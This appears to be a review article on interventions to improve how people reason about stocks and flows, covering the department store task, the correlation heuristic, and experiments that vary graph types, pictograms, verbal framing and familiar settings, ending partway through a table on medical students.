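# Interventions to improve human stock-and-flow reasoning

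## Stocks, flows and the mistakes people make about them

Stock-and-flow reasoning is the skill of working out how much of something there is from how fast it comes in and how fast it goes out. People rely on it to keep a bank account above zero or lose weight, firms to manage inventory, and governments to manage debt. It also matters to anyone who approves a long series of small actions with cumulative effects, whether a person or an AI system takes them.

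Many people reason badly about stocks and flows, including people with a lot of mathematical training. Since 2000, researchers in system dynamics (a field that models how quantities accumulate and influence one another over time) have given adults very simple stock-and-flow problems and found that a large share get them wrong. They call this error stock-flow failure, which means wrongly inferring how a stock behaves from its flows, or which flows would produce a given stock. They have tried to correct it with different graphs, familiar stories, incentives, lessons, simulators and tools that do the adding up. To judge whether any of these work, it helps to know how to reason correctly about stocks and flows and what people tend to do instead.

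### The accumulation rule

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment and builds up or drains over time, such as the water in a tub or the people in a store. A flow is the rate at which something enters the stock (the inflow) or leaves it (the outflow). Stocks and flows have different units, such as litres for the water in the tub and litres per second for the tap and the drain. The net flow is the inflow minus the outflow. The stock rises when the net flow is positive, falls when it is negative and stays constant when the inflow and outflow are equal.

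When time moves in equal steps, such as minutes, the rule is:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + I(t) − O(t)

Here S(t) is the stock at the end of step t, while I(t) and O(t) are the amounts that entered and left during that step. For flows that vary continuously, the running sum becomes an integral, with t running from the starting time t₀ to the time T:

S(T) = S(t₀) + ∫ [I(t) − O(t)] dt

Equivalently, dS/dt = I − O, which means the slope of the stock at any moment is the net flow at that moment. On a graph with one line for inflow and another for outflow, the area between the lines is the amount the stock has gained or lost.

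A stock can keep rising even while its inflow falls. Suppose a tap delivers 10 litres a minute into a tub that drains at 4 litres a minute. If the tap is turned down to 6, the tub still gains 2 litres a minute. The water stops rising only when the tap is down to 4.

### A store over twelve minutes

The standard test is the department store task. Participants see how many people enter and leave a store each minute, then say when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) used a 12-minute version, which is short enough to work through by hand. The first three columns below are the paper's data, and the other two follow from the rule.

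| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | Change in the stock since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

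The store gains 12 people over the first six minutes. In minute 7, eight people enter and eight leave, so the number inside stays at its peak. After that, more people leave than enter, and by the end of minute 12 the store holds 12 fewer people than at the start. It is therefore fullest after minutes 6 and 7 and emptiest after minute 12. These times don't depend on how many people were inside at the start, because a different starting number would raise or lower the stock by the same amount in every minute.

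A quicker method avoids most of the arithmetic. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so the number inside peaks when the rate of leaving first exceeds the rate of entering. Because that number rises and then falls, it must be lowest at the start or the end of the period. The store gains 12 people before the peak and loses 24 after it, so the low point is at the end.

Net inflow is largest in minute 2, when five more people enter than leave, and net outflow is largest in minute 9, when nine more leave than enter. Someone who looks for the biggest flow would get both answers wrong, naming minute 2 as the fullest and minute 9 as the emptiest. After minute 2 the store has gained only half of the people it will eventually gain, and after minute 9 it still holds one more person than at the start.

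Such answers rest on the mistaken assumption that a stock follows the same pattern over time as its inflow or net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic. In a cruder form, a person ignores the outflow and picks minute 4, when the most people (14) entered.

### How people do on the test

The first well-known evidence came from *Bathtub dynamics* (2000), in which Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman showed graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water over time. Cronin and Gonzalez report in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* (2007) that only 36% got it right, even though the patterns were simple and these students were among those most expected to do well. In 2002, Sterman introduced the department store task, again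 with MIT graduate students. He found that 94% could read the flows off the graph, but 42% could answer the questions about the stock.

Cronin and colleagues set the baseline that most later work refers to by giving a 30-minute version of the store problem to 173 graduate students at the start of an MIT course in systems thinking. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They had about ten minutes to answer four questions. Two asked when the most people entered and when the most people left, which tests only whether someone can read the graph. The other two asked when the most and the fewest people were in the store. The researchers accepted any answer within one minute of the right one.

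The students had no trouble reading the graph, with 96% finding the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. Giving half of the students the stock questions first made no difference.

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. In this version, the inflow peaks at minute 4 and the net inflow at minute 8. The inflow and outflow lines cross at minute 13, when the store is fullest. For the fullest moment, 29% of the students chose minute 8 and only 3.5% chose minute 4, so most of those who went wrong understood that people leaving mattered. They mistook the peak of the net inflow for the peak of the stock. Students made the same mistake about the emptiest moment, with 30% choosing the minute with the largest net outflow, about as many as answered correctly.

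Another 17% said that nobody could determine when the store was fullest, and 25% said the same about when it was emptiest. Perhaps some were thinking that they hadn't been told how many people were in the store at the start. They would need that number to work out how many people were inside, but not to tell when the store was fullest or emptiest.

A broader sample did much worse than the MIT graduate students. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, recruited 957 adults online, with a median education of "some college", and showed each of them one of several versions of the store graph. Again nearly everyone could read the flows (96% and 93%), but only 18% found the minute when the store was fullest and 13% the minute when it was emptiest. Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015), in *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding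 of Accumulation?*, reproduced the failure with 400 participants. The task began in American universities but has since been used elsewhere, including with engineering students in India by Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023) in *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*

The correlation heuristic explains a good part of this error, but not all of it. Among the wrong answers about the fullest minute in the online sample, 38% named the peak of the net inflow and 13% the peak of the inflow. A third said the answer could not be determined. In *Thinking Aloud While Solving a Stock‐Flow Task*, Korzilius, Raaijmakers and colleagues (2014) studied the question more directly by having people talk through the problem as they worked on it. Some described the heuristic, pointing to the moment with the biggest difference between inflow and outflow. Others reached wrong answers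 through different reasoning. An intervention aimed only at the correlation heuristic would therefore leave some of the error uncorrected.

### Drawing the stock

Questions about the fullest minute give ambiguous evidence. Someone who picks the peak of the net inflow may believe that the stock copies the flow from beginning to end, or may just have picked the most striking point on the graph. Cronin and Gonzalez noticed that almost all the wrong answers in one of their experiments fell either on the peaks of the two lines or where the gap between them was widest, all of which catch the eye.

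Cronin and colleagues therefore used a drawing task in the last of their five experiments. They had already varied the display, the story, the incentives and the preparation people received, but the problem persisted. 282 MIT graduate students saw a graph of people entering and leaving a store over 30 minutes and sketched the number of people inside on an empty graph below it. The graph had no numbers on the vertical axis, so the students had nothing to calculate. A drawing counted as correct if it rose, fell, stayed level, steepened and flattened at the right times.

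Each student got one of eight patterns. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong drawings that had the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

| Flows shown | Correct path of the stock | Wrong drawings | Wrong drawings that copied a flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constant, more leaving than entering | Falls in a straight line | 17% | 33% |
| Both decline in parallel | Straight line | 22% | 56% |
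| Outflow constant, inflow rises steadily until it meets it | Falls ever more slowly | 42% | 69% |
| Outflow constant, inflow starts level with it and rises steadily | Rises ever faster | 56% | 89% |
| Outflow constant, inflow falls steadily until it meets it | Rises ever more slowly | 44% | 80% |
| Outflow constant, inflow climbs to meet it halfway, then drops back | Falls, levels off, falls again | 69% | 56% |
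| Outflow constant, inflow starts level with it, peaks halfway, then drops back | Rises in an S-shape | 47% | 57% |
| Outflow constant, inflow starts level with it and rises in an S-shape | Rises ever faster, then in a straight line | 81% | 89% |

Overall, 46% of the drawings were wrong, and 71% of those copied the shape of a flow. This is much stronger evidence for the correlation heuristic than students choosing a single minute, because these students had to draw the whole path.

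Students did best when the net flow was constant, worse when the inflow followed a sloping straight line, and worst when it curved. Copying rose from 47% of wrong drawings when the net flow was constant to 80% when the inflow sloped, but it did not rise further for the curved patterns. Cronin and colleagues had expected something like this because they thought people fall back on a shortcut when a problem gets harder. But some students failed even when both flows were constant. A third of the wrong drawings in that case were flat lines, as if a level flow meant a level stock.

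The 46% does include two kinds of mistake, one much more serious than the other. A person who gets the shape of the path wrong will misjudge how soon a limit arrives, while one who gets the direction wrong may do the opposite of what the situation calls for. In the fourth pattern, nearly everyone who went wrong drew a straight rising line where the correct path curves upward. They knew that the store was filling and missed only that it was filling ever faster. In the third pattern, 44% of the wrong drawings copied the rising inflow, so they showed the store filling while more people were leaving than entering. In the fifth, a third of the wrong drawings showed the store emptying when it was filling, and almost half had the right direction but the wrong shape. The 71% includes these last drawings, in which a rising straight line mirrors a falling one.

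### When copying the flow works, and when it does not

The heuristic sometimes works, which is presumably why people still use it. Things that occur together are often related, and Cronin and colleagues give the example of eating certain mushrooms and falling ill. A stock also looks like its net flow when growth is exponential. If the net flow at time t is exp(gt), where g is the growth rate, the stock is exp(gt)/g plus a constant that depends on the starting amount, so the two curves have the same shape.

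If a stock starts at 1 and its net flow is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, the stock grows to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. It is always twice the latest flow, so someone using the heuristic of copying the flow's pattern would be right every year. If the net flow then drops back to 8, the stock rises to 40, but the same person would predict a fall.

Many economic quantities grow more or less exponentially for long stretches, so experience can make the heuristic look reliable until the trend breaks. For example, Cronin and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.80 between the American federal deficit (a flow) and the national debt (a stock) for 1950 to 2005. Despite this correlation, a smaller deficit still adds to the debt, which falls only if the government runs a surplus. The deficit reached $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, up $217 billion in a year, and the debt stood at more than $40 trillion,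 according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). If the government reversed that whole increase next year, the deficit would fall by 11%, but the debt would still grow by nearly $1.8 trillion.

Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere works the same way. Emissions are the inflow and absorption by land and oceans is the outflow, so the amount in the air can keep rising while emissions fall. Someone who read only the title of the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) might think the amount was falling too. The project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but it expects slightly higher emissions from land-use change, such as deforestation, to raise the total from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. It puts the atmospheric concentration at 427.7 parts per million, 54% above the pre-industrial level.

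The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere can rise even when total emissions fall. Cronin and colleagues wrote in 2008 that human emissions were roughly double the rate at which natural processes remove the gas. If emissions are 2 units a year and removal is 1, a 10% cut brings emissions to 1.8, and the stock still grows by 0.8 units a year. If removal stays the same, emissions have to halve before the growth stops. Yet in experiments by Sterman and Booth Sweeney, most adults expected the concentration to follow emissions, and so believed it could level off while emissions stayed above removal. People who think this way will tend to think a slowdown in emissions is enough, and will probably struggle to judge climate policy well.

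### Four tests of an intervention

An aid might raise scores on the department store task by helping people understand accumulation better, or just by drawing their attention to the right spot on the graph. Four tests can distinguish between these effects and show whether either is useful in practice.

The least demanding standard is that people who have the aid answer the aided problem better than similar people who do not. The groups have to be similar because unaided scores vary so much. Without help, 44% of MIT students and 18% of online adults found the minute when the most people were in the store, so an aid could look very powerful or quite useless depending on which group's scores it was compared with.

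Transfer means better performance on a problem that differs from the one used in the intervention. For instance, looking for the point where the two lines cross works for the store graph but doesn't help with a drawing problem in which both flows are constant and the lines never meet. A person who understands the accumulation rule can solve both. It matters a great deal how different the new problem is, because a bathtub problem with the same numbers is a much easier test than a problem with a new pattern of flows.

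Retention is improvement that researchers can still measure weeks, months or years later. If they test people ten minutes after explaining the rule, they may find little more than that people remember the explanation. Retention and transfer matter most for lessons and practice, which have to keep working after the teacher or simulator is gone. A tool needs neither if it is available whenever someone makes the judgement and covers the problem at hand.

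The last test, and in practice the most important, is whether people make better decisions. In experiments described in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, participants misread graphs of accumulation because they relied on superficial features or prior beliefs, and this made their forecast-based decisions less accurate. But it does not follow that better understanding leads to better decisions, or that good decisions are a sign of understanding. O’Neill, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?*, reviewed 32 empirical studies from 2010 to 2024 and found that researchers usually measure understanding and decisions separately. People can get better at running a simulated system by becoming familiar with its controls, and grasping a few key relationships is sometimes enough to decide well.

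Most of the studies in the review measured learning minutes or hours after the intervention, so transfer and retention remain largely unexamined. Only eight looked at decision performance, all in the laboratory, and O'Neill and colleagues found no field evidence that working with a model improves real-life decisions.

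## Changing how the flows are displayed

The store problem usually comes as a graph with one line for people entering and another for people leaving. Some people who fail it may understand accumulation but have trouble reading the graph. If so, the easiest remedy would be to show the same flows differently. Researchers have tried bars, tables, written lists, small pictures and line graphs of different shapes. Most of these changes helped a little or not at all. Pictures of small tubs and bus passengers helped a great deal, but the benefit disappeared when the same people went back to line graphs.

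### How a display could help

Changing the display could make the numbers easier to read. To keep a running count of the people in the store, someone using the graph has to read two values off it for each minute, subtract one from the other, and add the result to a total held in memory. With a table, they don't have to read the values off a graph. If people fail because they misread the graph, they should do better with a table or a written list.

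A display could also hide what misleads people. On a line graph, the widest gap between the lines stands out. It marks the peak of the net flow, which is the wrong answer that the correlation heuristic suggests. In a table covering 12 minutes, readers have to do 12 subtractions to find the widest gap. Hiding the gap makes the wrong answer less tempting, but it doesn't teach people how stocks work.

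The most ambitious idea is to make each flow look like an amount that somebody adds or takes away. For example, a drawing of nine small figures entering a store might suggest that those nine people are now inside. A point on a line at the height of 9 doesn't suggest this, or even look much like nine people.

### Lines, bars, tables and text

In their first experiment, Cronin and colleagues compared four displays of the 12-minute store data. Each of 271 graduate students from a later term of the same MIT course saw either a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph that listed the numbers minute by minute. The researchers thought bars might work better than lines, because a line suggests a continuous stream, whereas people enter a store one at a time and each number is a total for the minute. They also thought a table might work better than a paragraph, because its numbers are already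 lined up for subtraction.

The results cover 264 of the students, and the figures are the shares who answered correctly.

| Display | Students | Most entering | Most leaving | Most in store | Fewest in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 63 | 94% | 87% | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 64 | 95% | 95% | 69% | 55% |
| Table | 78 | 83% | 77% | 54% | 45% |
| Text | 59 | 86% | 75% | 47% | 42% |

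If people were misreading the graph, tables and text should have helped most, but students who got the numbers directly did no better on the two questions about the stock than students who saw a graph. They were worse at finding the busiest minutes for entering and leaving (85% and 76%, against 94% and 91% with the two kinds of graph), which makes sense because a peak is easier to spot on a graph than in a column of figures. Trouble reading graphs is therefore a poor explanation for the failure on the stock questions, at least among MIT graduate students.

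Showing students less data also made little difference. The earlier MIT class, which saw 30 minutes of data, scored 44% and 31% on the stock questions. The students who saw the line graph with 12 minutes of data scored 52% and 41%. These differences of 8 and 10 points are small enough to be due to chance. The students also came from classes in successive years, although the same instructor gave both classes the problem at the same point in the term.

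The bars did better than the other three displays on both stock questions. Their clearest lead over the line graph was on the "most in store" question, at 69% to 52%. Cronin and colleagues report a p-value of .07 for this difference, which means that if the two displays worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%. Cronin and colleagues therefore described the support for bars as weak at best and concluded that the display did not cause the failure.

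It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that bars make no difference. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would bounce around if someone repeated the experiment with new students, is:

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 64 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 63) ≈ 0.085

The standard error of the observed 17-point gap is 8.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from roughly 0 to 34 points. Bars could therefore have anywhere from no benefit to preventing about 70% of the errors that people make with the line graph. With around 64 students per group, the researchers would have missed a true gain of 15 points more often than not.

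The result could also overstate how much the bars help. Cronin and colleagues compared the displays in several ways and on several questions, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look promising by chance. Only a larger experiment could settle the size of the effect. But the bars didn't solve the problem, because 31% of the students who saw them still misidentified the fullest minute and 45% misidentified the emptiest.

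### Why the line graph draws people to the wrong minute

The displays differed much more in the kinds of mistake they produced than in the number. Cronin and colleagues had predicted that people would choose the peak of the net flow most often when they could see it easily. Of the wrong answers about the fullest minute, 44% were the peak of the net inflow with the line graph, compared with 16% with bars, 6% with text and 3% with the table. Differences this large would be unlikely by chance. For the fullest and emptiest minutes combined, the p-value was .016 for lines against bars and .0003 for graphs against tables and text.

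Of all the students who saw the line graph, roughly a fifth picked the peak of the net inflow as the fullest minute, compared with about 5% of those who saw bars. That difference of around 15 points is almost the same size as the bars' lead in correct answers. About a fifth of students said that nobody could determine the answer, whichever display they saw. So if the bars did help, they seem to have helped students who would otherwise have picked the peak of the net inflow.

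With the table, the same error almost disappeared, yet only 54% of the students answered correctly. About a quarter of the students who saw the table said the answer could not be determined, and a few named the first minute or another minute with no obvious significance. The table hides the misleading peak but doesn't show students where the right answer is. Bars may do better because they hide the widest gap but make it fairly easy to see when the "leaving" bar first becomes the taller of the pair. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

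This also means that the correlation heuristic partly depends on how the flows are displayed. Someone who picks the widest gap on a line graph may not firmly believe that stocks copy flows, and may choose that point only because it is the most striking and they have no better idea. Cronin and colleagues' later drawing task shows that many people do hold this belief. But if a different graph only makes the wrong answer less tempting, a researcher who counts only errors at the peak could easily conclude that people understand accumulation better.

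### Changing the shape of the lines

If a line graph causes trouble, another option is to keep the lines and make the useful parts easier to see. Someone who knows what the area between the inflow and outflow lines represents can find the minute when the stock is lowest by comparing the area before the lines cross with the area after. People may fail because they can't tell which area is larger.

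Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with 18 versions of the store graph. The lines crossed at minute 10, 15 or 20. One of the two areas was two, three or four times as large as the other, and the larger one came either before or after the crossing. In every version the number of people in the store rose to a single peak and then fell, so the researchers could change the look of the flows without changing the basic path of the stock. The 957 online participants first saw all 18 graphs in random order and said as quickly as possible which area was larger. Each then answered the four standard questions about one graph, chosen at random.

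The online participants got about 98% of the area comparisons right, and 59% of them made no mistakes in all 18. Cronin and colleagues had found the same on a much smaller scale when they showed the original graph to 12 support staff at MIT's business school, who all picked out the larger area. Yet fewer than one in five of the online participants then found the minute when the stock was highest, and even fewer found the minute when it was lowest. The second question requires the same comparison they had just practised 18 times in a row, but hardly any of them used it.

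People compared the areas more accurately when one was three or four times the other than when it was only double, and they also did better when the lines crossed in the middle or on the right of the graph. But the crossing point, the ratio of the areas and the position of the larger area did not significantly predict, alone or in any combination, who answered the stock questions correctly.

This is stronger evidence for a small or absent effect than Cronin and colleagues had for bars. About 320 people saw each position of the crossing point, so a 95% interval for the difference between two positions on the fullest-minute question would extend about 6 percentage points either way, compared with 17 for bars versus lines. A large benefit from moving the crossing point would probably have shown up.

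Gonzalez and colleagues also found that the people who were best at comparing areas were not the best at the stock questions. The data were between 19 and 29 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nearly everyone was so good at comparing areas that their scores varied little. The averages are better evidence that people can see the areas well but most don't know that the areas have anything to do with how many people are in the store.

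All 18 versions were line graphs, so the experiment can't show whether another kind of picture would work better. Participants often said that the answer could not be determined, and Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that some did so because they couldn't always rely on the peaks in these graphs. People given Cronin and colleagues' table also swapped one mistake for another.

### Drawing each flow as a small amount

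*Does the Modification of the Representation Format Affect Stock-Flow-Thinking?* (Brockhaus, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest gains from any change of display. It builds on an earlier suggestion that people fail at these problems mainly because they have trouble telling stocks from flows. The researchers wanted to turn each minute's flow into a "temporary stock", meaning all the water or people that arrive or leave in that minute.

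Researchers had some reason to expect that pictures would work. People reason better about probabilities, for example, when they see counts of cases instead of percentages. Otto Neurath, who published a book in 1936 about a picture language for statistics, also objected to line graphs for this kind of data. A line showing how many guests enter a hotel on several days appears to give a figure for every hour and minute in between, although no such figures exist. Neurath preferred rows of simple pictures and thought they would appeal to people who dislike numbers and graphs.

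Brockhaus and colleagues gave 90 students three problems, each covering 12 time steps. In one, the inflow jumped between levels. In another it rose and fell in straight lines, and the third had irregular numbers like those in the store problem. They divided the students into three groups of 30, which saw the same flows in different forms:

- The line-graph group saw ordinary graphs and drew the path of the stock on an empty graph.
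- The tub group saw each minute's inflow and outflow as water in small tubs, which emptied into or filled from a big one. They marked the water level on a row of empty tubs, one for each minute.
- The bus group saw small figures getting on and off a bus each minute, and filled in boxes on a grid to show how many passengers were on board.

Suppose 8 litres flow in and 5 flow out in one minute. A student in the tub group sees one small tub holding 8 litres and another holding 5, and has to mark the next big tub 3 litres higher than the last. A student in the line-graph group sees two points, one at 8 and one at 5, and has to know that the gap between them is how much the stock rises.

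Students got two points for a fully correct answer to each of the three problems and one point for getting only the direction of the stock right, for a maximum of six. After allowing for sex and subject of study, the tub group scored about 2.5 points more than the line-graph group, and the bus group about 2.2 points more. Between 57% and 83% of the students with pictures solved each problem completely, compared with 23% to 30% of those with line graphs. No other change of display has produced nearly as large an improvement.

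Brockhaus and colleagues think the tubs did slightly better than the bus because the tubs had larger marks at 5, 10 and 15 litres, while the bus passengers stood in rows of three, which are awkward to count. If so, some of the difference between displays comes from how easy the arithmetic is rather than from how well people understand accumulation.

The pictures also narrowed the differences between groups of students. With line graphs, men did much better than women (a partial correlation of .60), but with pictures there was almost no difference (.07). The advantage of natural science students shrank too. This fits Neurath's view that pictures help people who dislike graphs. Some narrowing is also expected whenever a problem gets easier, because groups have less room to differ when most people in both succeed.

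### No gain when the line graphs came back

Every student then solved two more problems, both shown as line graphs. One was a drawing problem about water, and the other was to find when a bus had the most passengers. If students had learned from the pictures how stocks accumulate, the tub and bus groups should have done better than the group that had seen only line graphs.

The three groups scored about the same, and the line-graph group did a little better than the bus group. Of the 25 students who had solved the first problem correctly with tubs, only 11 went on to solve the drawing problem with a line graph.

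The comparison between whole groups suggests that the pictures neither helped nor hurt performance on the new drawing problem. Brockhaus and colleagues also compared only the students who had solved the earlier problems, but this comparison is biased against the pictures. Among those who had solved the jumping-inflow problem, 78% of the line-graph group solved the new drawing problem, compared with 44% of the tub group. Only seven to nine students in the line-graph group had solved each of the earlier problems, and they were presumably the ones who understood accumulation from the start. Most of the tub group had solved them, including many who would have failed without the tubs.

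Sixty students had seen pictures and 30 hadn't, so the 95% interval for the difference between the groups on a new problem extends about 22 percentage points either way. The researchers could therefore have missed some transfer from the pictures, but they would almost certainly have detected a gain as large as the one on the aided problems.

The most likely reason for the lack of transfer is that the pictures led people through a calculation without showing them why it worked. In the first round, the answer sheet changed along with the display. A row of 12 empty tubs prompts people to keep a running count, minute by minute, while people given an empty graph have to work out the method themselves. Someone can fill in all 12 tubs correctly without noticing the general rule that the water rises whenever more comes in than goes out, and without the tubs they are no longer prompted to count.

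This matters less if the pictures can stay, and Brockhaus and colleagues recommend pictures over line graphs for presenting stocks and flows. But small tubs suit small numbers and short periods. For larger quantities, they suggest using Neurath's method, in which each picture stands for a fixed number of people or litres. This would make the pictures harder to count one by one, and they may have worked because they were easy to count.

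### Pictures without the counting

The Chemnitz group designed a follow-up to address this problem by giving people less reason to calculate. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier, in *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, showed 149 students the births and deaths in a village and asked when its population was largest and smallest. A student who knew the accumulation rule could answer without keeping a running count. All groups answered the same questions in the same format, so only the display of the flows differed.

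One group saw line graphs, and the others saw rows of pictures. Some of the picture groups saw identical stick figures for births and deaths, while the rest saw babies for births and coffins for deaths. For half of the picture groups, the researchers also marked the difference between births and deaths so that students could see at once which was larger.

| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Line graph | 30% |
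| Stick figures | 48% |
| Stick figures, difference marked | 41% |
| Babies and coffins | 53% |
| Babies and coffins, difference marked | 44% |

People still did better with pictures than with line graphs (p = .02), but the gain was 11 to 23 points, much less than in the first study. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier think the earlier pictures worked so well because they led people to calculate the stock correctly at every step. The average gain here was about 17 points, the same as the advantage of bars over lines in Cronin and colleagues' experiment. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two experiments used different students and problems. Still, the match makes it more plausible that the advantage of bars was real, and that showing flows as separate amounts instead of continuous lines adds roughly 10 to 20 points.

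Marking the difference between births and deaths didn't help. A population grows for as long as births exceed deaths, so people who are shown which is larger need no other comparison to find the peak. Yet the groups with this extra help scored 7 and 9 points lower than the groups without it, differences small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, Gonzalez and colleagues' participants could see which area was larger but didn't use that information. In both cases, people apparently didn't know what the information implied about the stock.

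A smaller experiment gave an even weaker result. In *Iconic Signs and Stock Flow Performance*, Brockhaus and Sedlmeier had 25 people solve the same problem twice, once with pictures and once with a line graph, with a different problem in between. Overall, 36% were right with pictures, compared with 32% and 24% on the two stock questions with line graphs. Plus and minus signs worked about as well as pictures of babies and coffins, so the realism of the pictures doesn't seem to matter much.

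The order appeared to matter. People who started with pictures did better than those who started with line graphs, and on the question about the largest stock they kept some of this lead when they later saw the same flows as a line graph. This is the only hint in the Chemnitz experiments that a benefit from pictures might last once the pictures are gone. However, there were only about a dozen people in each order, and both problems used the same flows, though only about a fifth of the participants noticed. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier concluded that getting much higher scores will require more than changing the format.

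### Answering in words

All of these displays still require people to work out the stock from a record of the flows. A more radical change is to describe the problem in words instead of a graph. If graphs are the source of the confusion, this should eliminate most of the errors.

A conference abstract, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, reports an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75. About 80% solved stock-and-flow problems presented only in words. Smaller changes, such as giving people the initial stock, also reduced errors significantly, whatever the problems were about. The participants had varied educations and jobs, so an unusually mathematical sample can't explain the high scores.

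The researchers attribute people's failures on stock-flow problems largely to the format of the tasks in earlier studies. If they are right, most people understand accumulation but don't show it when the problem is presented in graphs, and their reasoning needs much less correction than Cronin and colleagues believed.

The claim is plausible for Cronin and colleagues' drawing task, because some of the MIT students who drew the wrong path may have known what was happening to the store but been unable to draw it as a curve.

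But a verbal problem may also be easier because it requires a less detailed answer. When the store in the drawing task filled at an increasing rate, only 44% of the students drew the right curve, but almost all the others drew a straight rising line. If the researchers had asked only whether the store was filling or emptying, about 94% would presumably have been right, even with the same graph and the same understanding.

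Cronin and colleagues' text display also casts some doubt on the claim. It presented the store problem entirely in words and asked for the answer as a minute, with no graph to read and nothing to draw. MIT graduate students scored 47% and 42%, no better than those who saw the line graph, so removing the graph isn't enough. Performance probably depends on how much work the words leave for the reader. The text display listed 24 separate numbers, and people had to find the pattern in them before they could apply any rule. A description that states the pattern outright, such as "more people are entering than leaving", leaves only one step.

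Most adults know that a tub fills when more water runs in than drains out, and the verbal results are good evidence that they can use this knowledge when a problem makes it easy to apply. But many can't recognise that the same knowledge applies to a graph or a list of numbers, or use it to work out when a stock will peak and how fast it will change. So graphs probably do hide some understanding, but it is more basic than what the store problem requires.

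Gonzalez and colleagues mention another experiment in which people made fewer errors when the questions drew attention to the overall trend of the flows rather than a single moment. This suggests that the wording of the questions affects errors. A good test of the claim about graphs would keep the questions and the required precision the same, and change only whether people got the flows as a graph or as a verbal description of the same trend.

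The 80% success rate on verbal problems is encouraging for people who will get the facts in words. But a manager who receives a graph of hires and departures, or a voter who sees one of emissions and absorption, has to find the relevant comparison without help. They will often get the answer wrong, even if they could have answered a simpler question about the same flows. Whoever prepares the graph could add a line for the stock itself, which, unlike redrawing the flows, would spare readers the inference.

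## Familiar stories and analogies

Researchers have tried three ways to help people apply what they know about bathtubs to less obvious stocks, such as people in a store or carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The simplest is to keep a problem's numbers but change its setting, for instance from a store to a bathtub. Another is to give people an analogy, such as that the atmosphere is like a bathtub. The third is to have people compare two problems and work out for themselves what the problems have in common.

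Putting a stock-and-flow problem in a familiar setting does little by itself to improve people's reasoning. Comparing carbon dioxide to debt leads more people to draw falling emissions, but some of them may do so only because they think debt is bad. Comparing two problems helps most when the next problem looks almost identical to them, so the improvement is weak evidence that people have learned the underlying rule.

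### The same numbers in a familiar setting

Familiar settings help with some other kinds of reasoning. In a well-known logic puzzle, most people find it hard to test a rule about cards with letters on one side and numbers on the other. They do much better when the rule is about employees who get a weekday off only if they worked at the weekend. Cronin and colleagues thought that people might likewise understand accumulation but not think to apply it to the number of people in a store, since shoppers rarely know or care how many others are inside.

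In their second experiment, 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University saw the 30-minute store graph with one of three sets of labels. The lines showed people entering and leaving a store, water entering and leaving a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars travelling in the same direction, where the stock is the distance between them. The researchers expected the bathtub and car versions to help because someone filling a tub watches the water level and a driver watches the gap to the next car.

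Neither the tub nor the cars reliably improved performance over the store. With the store, 22% of participants found the moment when the stock was highest, compared with 23% with the tub and 38% with the cars. For the moment when the stock was lowest, the figures were 17%, 31% and 31%.

The groups had only 18, 13 and 16 students, so these results can't exclude a useful benefit. Even with the tub and car groups combined, the 95% interval for their advantage on the first question runs from −17 to 34 percentage points. But if unfamiliarity were the only obstacle, most of the tub group should have succeeded, and only three of the 13 did. Cronin and Gonzalez also found no benefit from familiar settings in their earlier experiments.

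### Stories from people's own field

People may be familiar with bathtubs without having had to reason carefully about them. Doctors do have to reason about stocks, such as when they track how much fluid a patient receives and loses. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, therefore gave the store graph to 180 medical students and 180 students from a non-medical school. Each student got one of six stories, four of them medical. The table shows how many correctly identified when the stock was highest.

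| Stock | What the two lines showed | Medical students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a store | People entering and leaving | 69% | 27% |
| Body weight | Energy consumed and used | 47% | 30% |
| Body fluids | Intravenous fluid and urine | 33% | 3% |
| Bone tissue | Activity of cells that build and remove bone | 14% | 13% |
| Body temperature | Attempts to stay warm and to cool down | 7% | 3% |
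| Blood glucose | Production of glucagon and insulin, which raise and lower it | 6% | 0% |

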